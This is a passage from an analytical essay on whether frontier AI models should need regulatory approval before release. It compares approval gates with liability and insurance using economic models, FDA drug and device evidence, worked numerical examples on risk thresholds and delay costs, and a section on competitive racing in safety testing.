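- Did someone other than the company decide what to test and which results would count as a failure, and did they decide before the testing began?
- Will the authority see every result, including raw data and tests that the company abandoned?
- Does anyone repeat a random sample of the tests without warning?
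- What does the tester lose if its report proves false, and who would find out?
- Has it ever published a result that its funders, its political masters or its own staff didn't want? A tester that passes 98.7% of its clients may simply have good clients, but it should be able to show what happened to the rest.

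## When a gate beats punishment afterwards, and how high to set the bar

An approval gate makes every firm pay for tests, including firms whose products would never have hurt anyone. Liability is cheaper in that respect, because courts get involved only after an accident, and it lets each firm choose its own precautions. A gate is therefore worth its cost mainly where the threat of a lawsuit is too weak to make firms careful.

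Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compared the two methods on four points:

- Knowledge: liability suits risks that the firm understands better than a regulator would.
- Ability to pay: a firm has less reason to be careful if it could not pay for all the harm it might do.
- Chance of a lawsuit: a firm also has less reason to be careful if its victims are unlikely to sue.
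- Administrative cost: regulators cost money all the time, courts mostly after an accident.

He concluded that societies have mostly chosen sensibly, leaving ordinary accidents to the courts and regulating serious hazards to health and the environment. But the courts' cost advantage is smaller than it sounds. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2008) cites estimates that the legal process costs a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

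### Firms that cannot pay

Someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because either would take everything. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, starts from this example and shows that people and firms who can't pay for all the harm they might cause take too little care and engage in too many risky activities. An electric utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions in damage, since it can't lose more than it has.

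Suppose a small AI developer has assets of $200 million and is about to release a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion of damage. A $2 million safety programme would cut that chance to 1 in 5,000.

| | Without the programme | With the programme | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected harm to the public | $10 million | $2 million | $8 million |
| Expected payment by a developer with $10 billion | $10 million | $2 million | $8 million |
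| Expected payment by a developer with $200 million | $200,000 | $40,000 | $160,000 |

The programme's benefit to the public is four times its cost, and the rich developer would buy it. The small developer would spend $2 million to save $160,000. The programme pays for itself only if the developer has at least $2.5 billion in assets ($2 million ÷ 0.0008).

The table is based on strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm it causes. Courts more often apply a negligence rule, which makes a firm pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. Shavell points out that this rule gives firms a stronger incentive to take care, because a careful firm owes nothing. If reasonable care means running the programme, the threshold in the example falls to $2 billion.

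But a negligence rule requires a court to know what reasonable care is. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball considers tort law (the law of injury claims) reasonably well suited to ordinary harms from AI but weak at governing the development of frontier models. Many proposals would hold a developer responsible when a customer misuses its model to hurt someone else, and judges and juries would have to work out how much the developer should have done to prevent it.

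The largest AI developers could pay for a loss of $1 billion, so inability to pay is a poor argument for a gate against harms of that size. It is a better argument when the developer is small or the possible harm is far larger. A company with $500 billion that caused $10 trillion of damage could pay for at most a twentieth of it. It could pay even less if the $500 billion is its stock market value, because much of that value is expected future profit, which would shrink after a disaster.

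### Insurance and other ways to make firms pay

A law could make developers insure against the harm they might do. An insurer that charged careful firms less would give firms a reason to be careful, much as a regulator would. Shavell's analysis shows that this incentive depends on whether the insurer can see how careful a firm is. An insurer can easily check that a nuclear plant has a safety device, but may not be able to tell how well the plant trains its staff. If the insurer can't tell, compulsory cover could make the utility less careful than it was when its own $200 million was at stake.

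In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) is more optimistic about insurance for frontier AI, but thinks the market won't provide the right kind by itself. He proposes requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophes through a specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but it did not fund the research. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, an economic model of approval rules, report that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI from their corporate policies.

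Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), uses nuclear power as a precedent. American nuclear operators must carry insurance and help pay for large accidents at one another's plants, up to a legal limit. They also need a licence, so nuclear power is not an example of insurance replacing a gate.

A simpler rule would let only firms with enough assets operate. Shavell objects that this shuts out firms that could pay for the harm they cause on average. A chemical plant might have an expected loss of $100,000 and a worst case of several million. A rule based on the worst case would exclude an owner who could easily afford the expected loss. In AI, such a rule would protect the biggest companies from competition without making their models safer.

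### Harm that victims can't trace

Someone who loses their savings to a fraud written by a chatbot probably won't know which chatbot it was, or that one was involved. The company behind the chatbot will then pay nothing, however rich it is. A factory that pollutes may similarly escape a lawsuit because nobody can prove where an illness came from, or because it does a little harm to each of many people.

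Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, combines this with the inability to pay. Let *x* be what a firm spends on care, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident, *h* the harm, *y* the firm's assets and *q* the chance that someone sues. Society would like the firm to minimise

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*

but a firm that cares only about its own costs minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × (the smaller of *h* and *y*)

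Courts could correct for a low *q* by raising damages. If only one victim in ten can trace the harm to its source, making the firm pay ten times the harm restores the right incentive. This might work for everyday fraud, if a court could estimate how many victims never sue. It can't work for the largest harms, because a firm can't pay more than its assets are worth.

### Developers who think the risk is small

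A developer knows its model better than any official does, which counts in favour of liability. But it may know less than a government about how terrorists try to make weapons. It may also be too optimistic, which is the problem Guerreiro and colleagues study.

Suppose releasing a model is worth $50 million to its developer but might cause $10 billion in harm. The regulator puts the chance of harm at 1%, for an expected cost of $100 million. The developer puts it at 0.1% and expects to pay $10 million, so it releases the model, even though it would certainly be sued for any harm and could pay in full. If the regulator knew the developer's estimate, it could multiply the damages by ten to deter the release. But it doesn't know the estimate, and an optimistic developer has a strong incentive to claim it shares the regulator's.

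Guerreiro and colleagues find that, in their model, a two-stage gate solves this problem without the regulator having to learn what the developer believes. The regulator first either permits release at once or requires a trial with a limited number of users. After a trial, it either allows wider release or has the AI system withdrawn.

The weak point of their model is that it treats society's estimate of the risk as correct. If the developer is right and the regulator is too pessimistic, the approval requirement will hold back good AI models. The result also depends on how the model is set up. In an earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that approval alone was not enough, and that compulsory testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome if tests were cheap.

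### Courts and gates together

Thierer's argument for relying on existing law is strongest where a regulator already knows the industry, as with a bank's lending model or a hospital's diagnostic software. It is weaker for a general model that helps someone make a pathogen, because the model isn't a banking or medical product and the harm is done before a court hears the case.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects instead that a vetting agency would invite political favouritism and serve the firms it oversees. That is a reason to be wary of a gate, but it doesn't show that courts are enough. Cato itself considers a formal process like the FDA's more predictable than the informal pressure the White House put on AI companies in 2026, and wants Congress to set up a regime limited to significant risks.

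As Carpenter and Ezell noted, a gate doesn't rule out liability, and Shavell's model shows how the two can complement each other. A regulator that can't see each firm's circumstances has to set one standard for all of them, roughly suited to the average risk, which is too strict for the safest firms and too lax for the most dangerous. If firms can also be sued, the more dangerous ones have a reason to do more than the standard requires, so the regulator can set it lower than it otherwise would. Once *q* or *y* is very low, however, lawsuits add nothing and the regulator has to rely on the gate alone.

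For AI, this suggests a gate that covers only a few extreme dangers and leaves the rest to lawsuits and existing regulators. In a theoretical study of AI liability, Chen et al. similarly find that liability rules can handle ordinary risks well, but regulation may do better at limiting extreme ones.

Combining approval with liability raises the question of whether approval should protect a firm from being sued. American law is inconsistent. Full FDA approval of a medical device blocks many injury claims under state law, but approval of a brand-name drug usually doesn't. Schwartzstein and Shleifer show that such protection can be efficient when an activity's benefit to society is greater than the harm that too little care could cause. Courts make mistakes, and fear of those mistakes can deter firms from useful work. But an AI developer with that protection would have much less reason to look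 for dangers the regulator had missed.

### How sure a regulator should be

A regulator with a veto needs a rule for using it. Say a product brings a net benefit *B* if it is good and a net harm *H* if it is bad, and the regulator thinks the chance that it is good is *P*. Approval does more good than harm on average when

*P* × *B* > (1 − *P*) × *H*

Rearranging gives the bar:

*P* > *H* ÷ (*B* + *H*)

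With equal stakes, the product only has to be more likely good than bad. The bar rises as the harm grows relative to the benefit. These examples use invented numbers:

| Product | Benefit if good | Harm if bad | Approve if the chance that it is good exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drug for a deadly cancer | 180 healthy days per patient | 20 healthy days per patient | 10% |
| Mild painkiller | 1 healthy day per patient | 19 healthy days per patient | 95% |
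| Frontier AI model | $10 billion | $1 trillion | 99.01% |

The cancer drug is worth approving even if it will probably fail, because patients have little to lose. The painkiller must be almost certain to be safe, because people who already have aspirin gain little from it. The AI model should go ahead only if the chance of disaster is below 0.99%. That limit falls to about 0.1% if the disaster would cost $10 trillion. Under the FRONTIER Act, a proposed AI law, a regulator would similarly judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

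*B* and *H* should count only what the decision changes. If a refusal only delays the AI model by three months, *B* is the value of having it three months sooner. Researchers have tried to measure such losses for drugs. *H* is also smaller if criminals can already download an equally capable model.

Testing matters because it changes *P*. A regulator might start out thinking there is a 2% chance that an AI model is dangerous, which is too high for approval. It has a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If the model passes, the chance drops to about 0.4%, and the regulator can approve the model. But if the regulator had started at 5%, a pass would lower the chance only to 1.1%, and it still couldn't approve the model. Two honest regulators could therefore disagree after seeing the same test result because they started with different estimates.

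### A different error rate for each disease

Drug regulators don't usually state *P*. They apply the standard 2.5% limit on the chance that a useless drug passes by luck, and companies typically design the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a drug that works. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, note that these conventions came from other industries, particularly manufacturing. Throwing away a good part does much less harm than denying a dying patient a good drug.

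According to *Reinterpretation of the results of randomized clinical trials*, medical researchers generally treat a false positive as four times as serious as missing a real effect. In the formula, *H* is then four times *B*, which sets the bar at 80% for every disease.

Montazerhodjat and Lo instead calculated a separate error rate for each of 25 leading causes of death in the United States. They assumed that a drug either works or does nothing but cause side effects. They used national data on the burden of each disease to estimate how much harm each mistake would do, accounting for the number of patients affected and the people who get an ineffective treatment during the trial. Then they looked for the combination of trial size and error rate with the lowest expected harm.

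| Disease | Best chance of passing a useless drug |
| --- | --- |
| Pancreatic cancer | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 16.6% |
| Heart disease caused by high blood pressure | 8.1% |
| Usual standard for all diseases | 2.5% |
| Prostate cancer | 1.2% |

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) published a later version of the analysis in a journal. A 2017 draft of *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* gave ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. So whether the FDA is too conservative or too aggressive depends on the disease.

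The 27.9% is the chance that a useless drug passes the trial, not the share of approved drugs that would be useless. That share also depends on how many of the drugs companies test work. If half do, and the trial detects 80% of them, about 26% of the drugs that pass would be useless. If only one in ten works, about 76% would be, compared with 22% under the usual standard. A patient with nothing else to try might still accept a 24% chance that the drug works, which is above the 10% bar in the earlier example.

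The analysis measures harm to health but leaves out money, which matters a lot if three quarters of a group of expensive drugs do nothing. Looser standards would also give companies less reason to find out which drugs work. I think the figures are good evidence that one error rate can't suit every disease, but much weaker evidence for any particular number.

According to UCLA Anderson Review, the FDA already accepts a higher risk of failure for patients who have run out of options, but then struggles to defend decisions that look inconsistent. Patients' own preferences could help justify the differences. *Leveraging Patient Preference Information in Medical Device Clinical Trial Design* suggests that people with a serious, fast-moving illness may accept more uncertainty to get access sooner, while people with a milder condition may prefer to wait for better evidence.

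Asking users what risk they would accept works less well for AI than for drugs. A cancer patient who takes a drug gets both the possible benefit and the possible harm. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, most of the victims will have had no say in the risk and may never have used the model.

### Why officials may set the bar too high

When a regulator approves a drug that kills people, the victims can be identified and their families know whom to blame. When it refuses a drug that would have saved people, those patients die of their disease, and usually nobody can tell which of them the drug would have helped. An official who wants to avoid trouble will therefore worry more about wrongly approving a drug than about wrongly refusing one.

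Suppose an official weighs the harm from a bad approval five times as heavily as it deserves. In the formula, *H* then counts as 100 days instead of 20, which raises the bar for the cancer drug from 10% to 36%. The official would refuse a drug with a 25% chance of working, although approving it would give patients an average of 30 more healthy days each (0.25 × 180 − 0.75 × 20).

The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, argues that fear of blame has made the FDA too cautious in this way. It cites Montazerhodjat and Lo, but their results only partly support the argument. They suggest the FDA is too lenient on prostate cancer drugs, which fear of approving bad drugs would not explain. Companies and organised patients also press officials to approve drugs, and the FDA's leaders cut the default number of pivotal trials in 2026 despite the risk of blame.

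An AI regulator might not lean the same way. When it refuses a model, the developer has a large audience and customers know what they are missing. When it approves a harmful one, the harm may be hard to trace, as with the chatbot fraud, so an official might never be blamed for it. The agency could end up too lenient about gradual, untraceable harm and too strict about anything that resembles a famous disaster.

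One partial remedy is for the regulator to publish its estimates of *B*, *H* and *P* with each decision, and to later review its refusals as well as its approvals. Outsiders could then check whether it was applying the bar it claimed to.

### What waiting is worth

Besides approving or rejecting a product, the regulator can wait and find out more. Waiting can be the best option even for a product that clears the bar.

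Suppose a model would bring benefits of $10 billion over two years but has a 3% chance of causing an irreversible $300 billion disaster. Releasing it now is worth $0.7 billion on average (0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 300), so the regulator would approve it under the rule. But suppose six months of testing would reveal for certain whether the model is dangerous. Waiting would lose a quarter of the benefits, but the regulator would release the model only if it was safe, which is worth about $7.3 billion on average (0.97 × 7.5). Even with an imperfect test that never flags a safe model, waiting is better if the test catches at least 27% of dangerous ones.

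If the developer could switch the model off early enough to limit the damage to $10 billion, releasing it now would be worth $9.4 billion, and waiting would be a mistake. Waiting would also be a mistake if the regulator learned nothing in the six months.

Economists disagree about AI partly because they make different assumptions on these two points. Guerreiro and colleagues describe a model by Acemoglu and Lensman in which people learn about the risk of disaster as time passes, whether or not they use the technology, which favours delay. In a model by Gans, people learn by using the technology, which can justify adopting it faster if they can reverse the decision. Each model could be right about different dangers. A developer can learn about false answers from ordinary use and correct them, but it would be dangerous to learn about help with bioweapons that way.

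A trial with limited users is a compromise between the two. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model to a restricted group in April 2026 to learn about its risks first. Anthropic did this voluntarily, but under the paper's proposal a regulator could require it. An open-weight release can't be staged like this, because one copy is enough to supply everyone. Some harms may also take years to appear, so a trial that finds no problems offers only limited reassurance.

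### When nobody knows the odds

The approval rule needs a value for *P*, and for some dangers of AI there may be no good way to get one. Carpenter and Ezell distinguish two problems. People may be able to list what might happen but not put probabilities on it, a situation the economist Frank Knight described. Worse, they may not be able to list it. For example, the stress tests that banks went through before the 2008 financial crisis didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices, because nobody had imagined one.

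Suppose some experts put the chance of disaster from the $10 billion AI model at 0.01% and others at 5%. The first estimate is below the 0.99% limit and the second is above it, so applying the rule gives opposite results. Averaging the estimates would give a single number, but the experts would still disagree.

A regulator that planned for the worst case would refuse almost every new model, because anyone can imagine a catastrophe for almost any of them. Refusing a model could also lead to a catastrophe, such as an epidemic that the model would have helped to stop. Carpenter and Ezell warn that a horrifying scenario should not automatically lead to the strictest response, and that regulators should also consider how people would act to limit the damage.

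The regulator can still use the formula by solving it for the highest acceptable chance of disaster, then checking whether any credible estimate exceeds that limit. If none does, the exact probability doesn't matter. If some estimates exceed it and others don't, as is the case here, the regulator can look for a form of release that would be acceptable even to the pessimists.

Admitting fewer users may not achieve that. If the harm and the benefit both shrink by 90%, the bar stays where it was, although the regulator may learn something from the trial. Choosing the users carefully can do more, because misuse depends on who has access. If the model would bring vetted hospitals and laboratories $1 billion of benefit and could do $10 billion of harm, the acceptable chance of disaster rises to about 9%. Even the experts who put the chance of disaster at 5% could then agree to the release.

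The regulator could widen access later. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), by Koh and Sanguanmoo, studies a regulator that is learning about a technology but can't tell how much more the developers have learned. They show that a cap on use performs well here if the regulator raises it as evidence of safety improves and lowers it as the evidence worsens.

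## What a gate costs in delay, competition and innovation

An approval gate makes people wait for good products. It also stops firms from developing some products, because the trials and the wait would cost more than the products could earn. Economists have measured both effects for drugs and medical devices. Nobody has measured either for AI models, so most arguments about the drawbacks of an AI gate are analogies with those industries.

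### The fall in new drugs after 1962

Far fewer new drugs appeared after Congress made companies prove that their drugs worked. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that companies introduced an average of 42 drugs with a new active chemical each year between 1951 and 1962, but only 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. Teaching material from Stanford University reproduces his averages.

As the Becker Friedman Institute explains, Peltzman weighed the benefit of keeping ineffective drugs off the market against the loss of effective ones that never reached it. He concluded that the law had done more harm than good. To estimate the loss, he fitted an equation to data from 1948 to 1962 that predicted the number of new drugs from measures of demand, such as the number of prescriptions. He then forecast the number for the following years and attributed the whole gap between the forecast and the actual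 number to the law.

*Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) pointed out that other things had also changed. Thalidomide had made doctors and companies warier of new drugs. Researchers might already have made the easiest discoveries. Toxicology had become more sophisticated and expensive, and companies would have run some of the new tests anyway to protect themselves.

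Grabowski and his co-authors used Britain as a comparison, because it had experienced the same changes without the same law. Britain began to review the safety of new drugs before sale in 1963, but did not require proof that they worked until 1971. This table shows how many new drugs each country's industry discovered and introduced per million dollars of earlier research spending, adjusted for inflation:

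| Period | United States | Britain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

By the late 1960s, research productivity had fallen about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the British fall reflects every cause other than the American law, that law roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. More detailed estimates put the increase at 1.8 to 2.3 times, more than a third of the total rise in cost. Britain's productivity fell faster than America's after Britain tightened its own law in 1971.

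The comparison has only two years of British data from before the American law. But it probably understates the law's effect, because British companies also wanted to sell to Americans and had to meet the new standard. So the law seems to have caused a large part of the fall in new drugs, but not the whole fall, which is what Peltzman attributed to it.

It's harder to say how many of the missing drugs would have worked. Expert ratings that Peltzman collected suggested fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after 1962. The FDA's review found about 31% of older products ineffective, but it also covered combinations and new versions of existing drugs.

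### Faster reviews and rushed ones

By the 1980s, the FDA's drug reviews had become slow. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which drug companies pay the agency to review their applications. In return, the FDA had to act on 90% of applications within a deadline or face funding cuts. The deadline was 12 months for most drugs, later cut to 10, and 6 months for priority drugs. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review for emergency physicians, reports that the median approval time fell from 29 months in 1987 to 17 months within two years of the law.

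*Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) valued the faster reviews at $14 billion to $31 billion, shared between companies and patients. An earlier version, *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2005), put the gains at the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. It estimated that at most about 56,000 years of life were lost to drugs that companies submitted under the new system and later withdrew for safety reasons.

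The estimate of the losses is probably much too low, because it relied on side effects that patients, doctors and companies had reported to the FDA, and most side effects go unreported. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx from 1999 until 2004, when the company withdrew it because it increased the risk of heart attacks. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues used records from a Californian health plan to estimate that Vioxx had caused at least 88,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States, 44% of them fatal. At 16.2 years lost per death, the figure Philipson and his co-authors used, that comes to about 627,000 years of life (88,000 × 0.44 × 16.2), twice their highest estimate of what faster review had gained.

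An FDA official dismissed Graham's figure as the output of a model with many assumptions. The agency might also have approved Vioxx after a slower review, so these deaths don't measure the harm caused by faster review. But one wrongful approval of a popular product can outweigh the benefits of years of faster decisions.

The deadlines may have led the FDA to approve more drugs with serious safety problems. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied the dates of drug approvals from 1950 to 2004. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), they found that once the deadlines existed, the FDA was 3.4 times as likely to approve a drug in the two months before its deadline as at other times in the review. Approvals had not bunched this way before 1992. The trade magazine MM&M reported that 14% of the 97 drugs approved in those two months later had serious safety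 problems, compared with 3% of 216 others.

Those percentages amount to about 14 drugs in one group and 6 or 7 in the other, so reclassifying a few drugs could change the result a lot. The FDA disputed the analysis, according to Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* Difficult drugs might also take longer to review and so be approved close to the deadline. Carpenter and his co-authors found no sign of this when they checked whether drugs approved near the deadline were more often the first of their kind or had more often gone to an advisory committee.

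A later study by Downing and colleagues found a similar pattern. It covered 222 drugs, 52 of them approved within 60 days of the deadline, according to the BMJ. Healio (2017) reported that drugs approved near their deadlines had 1.9 times as many safety events as other drugs, while drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many as those with longer reviews. A quick review therefore doesn't seem dangerous in itself, perhaps because the FDA reviews the clearest cases fastest.

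Better evidence that haste does harm comes from the timing of holidays, which is unrelated to how difficult a drug is to review. NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020) summarises research by Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li, who found that approvals surge in December and before national holidays such as Thanksgiving, and that drugs approved in these surges have more reports of hospitalisations and deaths. They found no evidence that the December drugs were harder to review. They estimate that rushed reviews cause 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year, though the range is so wide that this is stronger evidence that rushing does harm than of how much harm it does.

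An AI regulator would probably have deadlines too, because developers would demand them. Carpenter told the Harvard News Office (2008) that steady growth in the FDA's resources might improve safety, though he doesn't want the agency to abandon its deadlines. An AI regulator could also have a third choice at the deadline, such as allowing release only to selected users while it finishes the tests.

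### Projects that take too long to test

Long trials also influence the drugs that companies try to develop. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) compares two trials of prostate cancer treatments. A trial in patients with advanced cancer, funded by a private company, took 3 years because researchers could soon see whether the treatment extended lives. A trial in patients with early cancer, funded by the US government's cancer institute, took 18 years.

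Patents widen the difference because a company usually files for one when it invents a drug, and the patent lasts 20 years. After a 3-year trial, the company could have up to 17 years of protected sales. After an 18-year trial, it would have at most 2, leaving aside any extension.

From 1973 to 2011, more than 17,000 cancer trials enrolled patients whose cancer had returned, about 6,000 enrolled patients whose cancer had not spread, and fewer than 500 aimed to prevent cancer. The longer wait for results in early-stage and prevention trials seems to explain part of this gap, though prevention may also be scientifically harder. Budish and his co-authors found no bias against early-stage patients in cancers where the FDA accepts surrogate endpoints, which give results sooner. They also found a stronger bias in privately funded trials than in public ones. They estimate that Americans diagnosed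 with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of longer waits for trial results.

The FDA's requirements are only part of the cause. The study's explanations are the way patents work and companies' preference for quick returns, but it can't show which matters more. Accepting more surrogate endpoints would shorten the trials, but some are misleading, as happened with the drugs for irregular heartbeats.

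AI developers rely less on patents, but their models go out of date quickly, which could have a similar effect. If a regulator took a month to test a chatbot and a year to test a model that runs laboratory equipment, developers would have a reason to build more chatbots. This is only an analogy, and the effect might be small.

### The first of its kind waits longest

*Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that the first company to seek approval for a new type of medical device waits about 7.2 months (34%) longer than the companies that follow. A delay that long costs at least 7% of the total expense of bringing a new high-risk device to market. Small firms were less likely to go first.

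The first device of its type took longer to approve than later ones, but approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was. They fell substantially once the FDA published objective guidelines for evaluating that type of device. So part of the delay seems to come from the agency working out what to ask for while the first applicant waits. An AI regulator could avoid some of this delay by publishing its tests and pass marks before the first application arrives.

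In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) found that when the FDA relaxed its rules for an existing type of device by moving it from Class III to Class II, patent filings and applications to the agency rose by 140 to 315% relative to similar devices. The biggest increases came from small firms with little experience of the FDA. Serious adverse events did not rise significantly.

When the FDA moved simpler devices from Class II to Class I, which requires little or no review, the number of new firms entering rose by 72% and the price of procedures using the devices fell by 32%. Serious adverse events also declined, mainly among devices from larger firms. Rogers thinks this was because companies lost a legal defence that FDA clearance had given them, which made lawsuits a greater risk. That risk mattered less to small firms that could go bankrupt, as Shavell's theory predicts.

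These were all established products. Rogers suggests that relaxing the rules while people are still discovering how a device fails can increase risk. Frontier models are at that stage, so his results support relaxing an AI gate later more than they support never having one.

A gate can increase sales if it gives buyers confidence. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, which compares European and American device rules, estimates that without information from required tests, the risk would shut down the market. It finds American requirements close to the best level and European ones too loose. This benefit would probably be smaller for AI, because huge numbers of people already use chatbots that no regulator has approved.

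### What a delay would cost in AI

Opponents of an AI gate often start with the FDA's delays. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* gives the example of the heart drug propranolol, a beta blocker that the FDA approved in 1968, three years after Europe did. It cites estimates that delays to this and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. It also argues that delaying a frontier model could be worse, because the model might help every part of the economy at once.

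There is good evidence that delaying a useful drug can kill people. Mulligan's *Peltzman Revisited* (2021) found that approving covid vaccines faster had enormous benefits, improving health and helping the economy recover. The claim that delaying AI models is also harmful extrapolates from cases like these. It may well be true of some models, but the harm depends on how long the wait is and what people can use in the meantime.

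Suppose a new model is worth $1.3 billion a month to its users and their current one is worth $1 billion. Each month of delay costs them only the $0.3 billion difference, because they can keep using the old model. If a better model will arrive in a year, the new one is worth $3.6 billion more than the old one over that time. Users would lose $3 billion of that to a ten-month review like the FDA's, and $0.3 billion to a one-month review. The loss would be much greater if the new model could do something important that no existing product could.

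According to the essay, AI models often last only 10 to 15 months. That is a strong reason not to copy the FDA's timetable, but a weak reason to reject a short review. Outside evaluators already finish their work in days or weeks, and a developer that tests its model for a month anyway would lose little if the regulator reviewed it during that month. If the gate is at release, the developer can also start building its next model while it waits, so the delays need not accumulate. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is cautious about new regulation but thinks short delays to finish safety testing are a reasonable compromise.

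A review meant to be short could still take a long time. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) supports mandatory vetting but concedes that agencies like the FDA can take years to act. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests frontier models, has a budget of $15 million, and Sexton wants it to have at least $100 million. Giving CAISI a veto without more staff would create a queue of models waiting for review.

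Delay could also leave people less able to defend themselves against cyberattacks. Attackers can use a model that finds weaknesses in software, but hospitals and banks can use it to fix those weaknesses first. Sexton would let trusted defenders of critical infrastructure use a new model before everyone else, and even the essay against an FDA for AI accepts that cybersecurity defenders should get early access. Early access solves much of the problem, though a small business without it would remain exposed if attackers got an equally capable model elsewhere.

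### Large developers and small ones

There is better evidence that a gate favours large companies, at least for medical devices. Stern found that small firms were less likely to be first to market, and Rogers found that they responded most when the rules were eased. Rogers cites a survey in which companies put the average cost of full approval at $75 million and of 510(k) clearance at $24 million. The 204 firms surveyed reported their own costs, and most were at an early stage.

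The cost of approval matters more to a small firm because much of it is fixed. If testing a model costs $5 million, the test adds 0.5% to the cost of a $1 billion project but 50% to that of a $10 million one. A law could avoid this by covering only frontier models, which few small companies can afford to build. Sexton also wants the rules to be light enough not to deter responsible competitors.

Exempting small companies altogether would be a mistake, because a small firm could make an open-weight model much more dangerous by modifying it, and could not pay for the harm if someone misused it. A better policy would exempt models with limited abilities, whoever makes them, and subsidise tests for small firms whose models need them. Small firms would still have less money than large ones to survive a long wait for approval.

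### Users who go elsewhere

If American models arrive later or with more restrictions, users may switch to foreign ones. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to customise and worked well. The Record's coverage of the report listed Airbnb and DoorDash among the examples. These companies switched without an approval law, so the report shows that switching is easy, but not how many more companies would switch because of a gate.

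A law could apply to every frontier model sold or hosted in the United States, wherever the developer is based. Foreign drug companies already have to satisfy the FDA to sell in the United States, so the British companies in Grabowski's comparison probably designed some of their research around American rules. A law could also restrict which models businesses use for sensitive work, and the House chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure.

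But a developer that gives its model away has no American sales to lose. Large companies and cloud providers would probably obey the law, while a criminal could download the weights and run them privately. Drugs have a milder version of this problem. Mulligan argues that patients waiting for an approved drug turn to treatments outside the FDA's control, some of them unsafe or useless. He says analyses of the FDA should take this into account.

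The gate would therefore prevent the most misuse when American models were well ahead of any model people could download. Otherwise, refusing to approve a model would mostly deprive users of its benefits.

### Testing longer than a rival

Without a common rule, a developer that spends longer on testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. Suppose two developers can each test for one month or three. Each would earn $10 billion if both tested for one month. The extra testing would save a developer $1 billion in accidents and lawsuits, but if only one did it, the other would launch first and take $2 billion of its sales. The first developer's earnings would be:

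| First developer's choice | Rival tests for one month | Rival tests for three months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test for one month | $10 billion | $12 billion |
| Test for three months | $9 billion | $11 billion |

Whatever the rival does, the developer earns $1 billion more by testing for one month than for three. The rival has the same incentive, so both test for one month and each earns $10 billion. If a gate required both to test for three months, each would earn $11 billion, and the public would be safer too.

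This argument depends on the value of launching first. If a two-month lead were worth only $0.5 billion, each developer would choose the longer test even without a law. Nobody has measured how much safety testing AI developers skip because of competition. Drug trials are an imperfect analogy, but they show that a common rule can protect careful firms, because a drug company that runs a proper Phase 3 trial doesn't lose the American market to a rival that skips one.

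Even with a gate, a careful developer would be at a disadvantage if an important foreign competitor could reach the same customers without approval. A gate at release would also leave developers free to race to build more capable models for internal use. And if the regulator took longer to review the first model of a new kind, as the FDA does with devices, the developer that came second could gain an advantage.

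## Whether tests of a frontier model can support a release decision

An approval gate is worth its delays only if the tests behind it can tell a dangerous model from a safe one. Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that let drug regulators rely on tests:

- Everyone knows exactly which product the regulator approved.
- The regulator knows which firms to supervise.
- Researchers know most of the things that can go wrong, and can measure how often they do.
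- The regulator can see that a firm has run a test, and what the result was.
- A firm can't easily develop the product in secret.

In 2024, they thought frontier AI might not meet these conditions yet but could later. They worried most that the rules would be hard to enforce and that nobody had established the warning signs of a catastrophe. Testers have since become much better at showing that a model is dangerous, but it has become harder to show that one is safe.

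### What exactly passed the test

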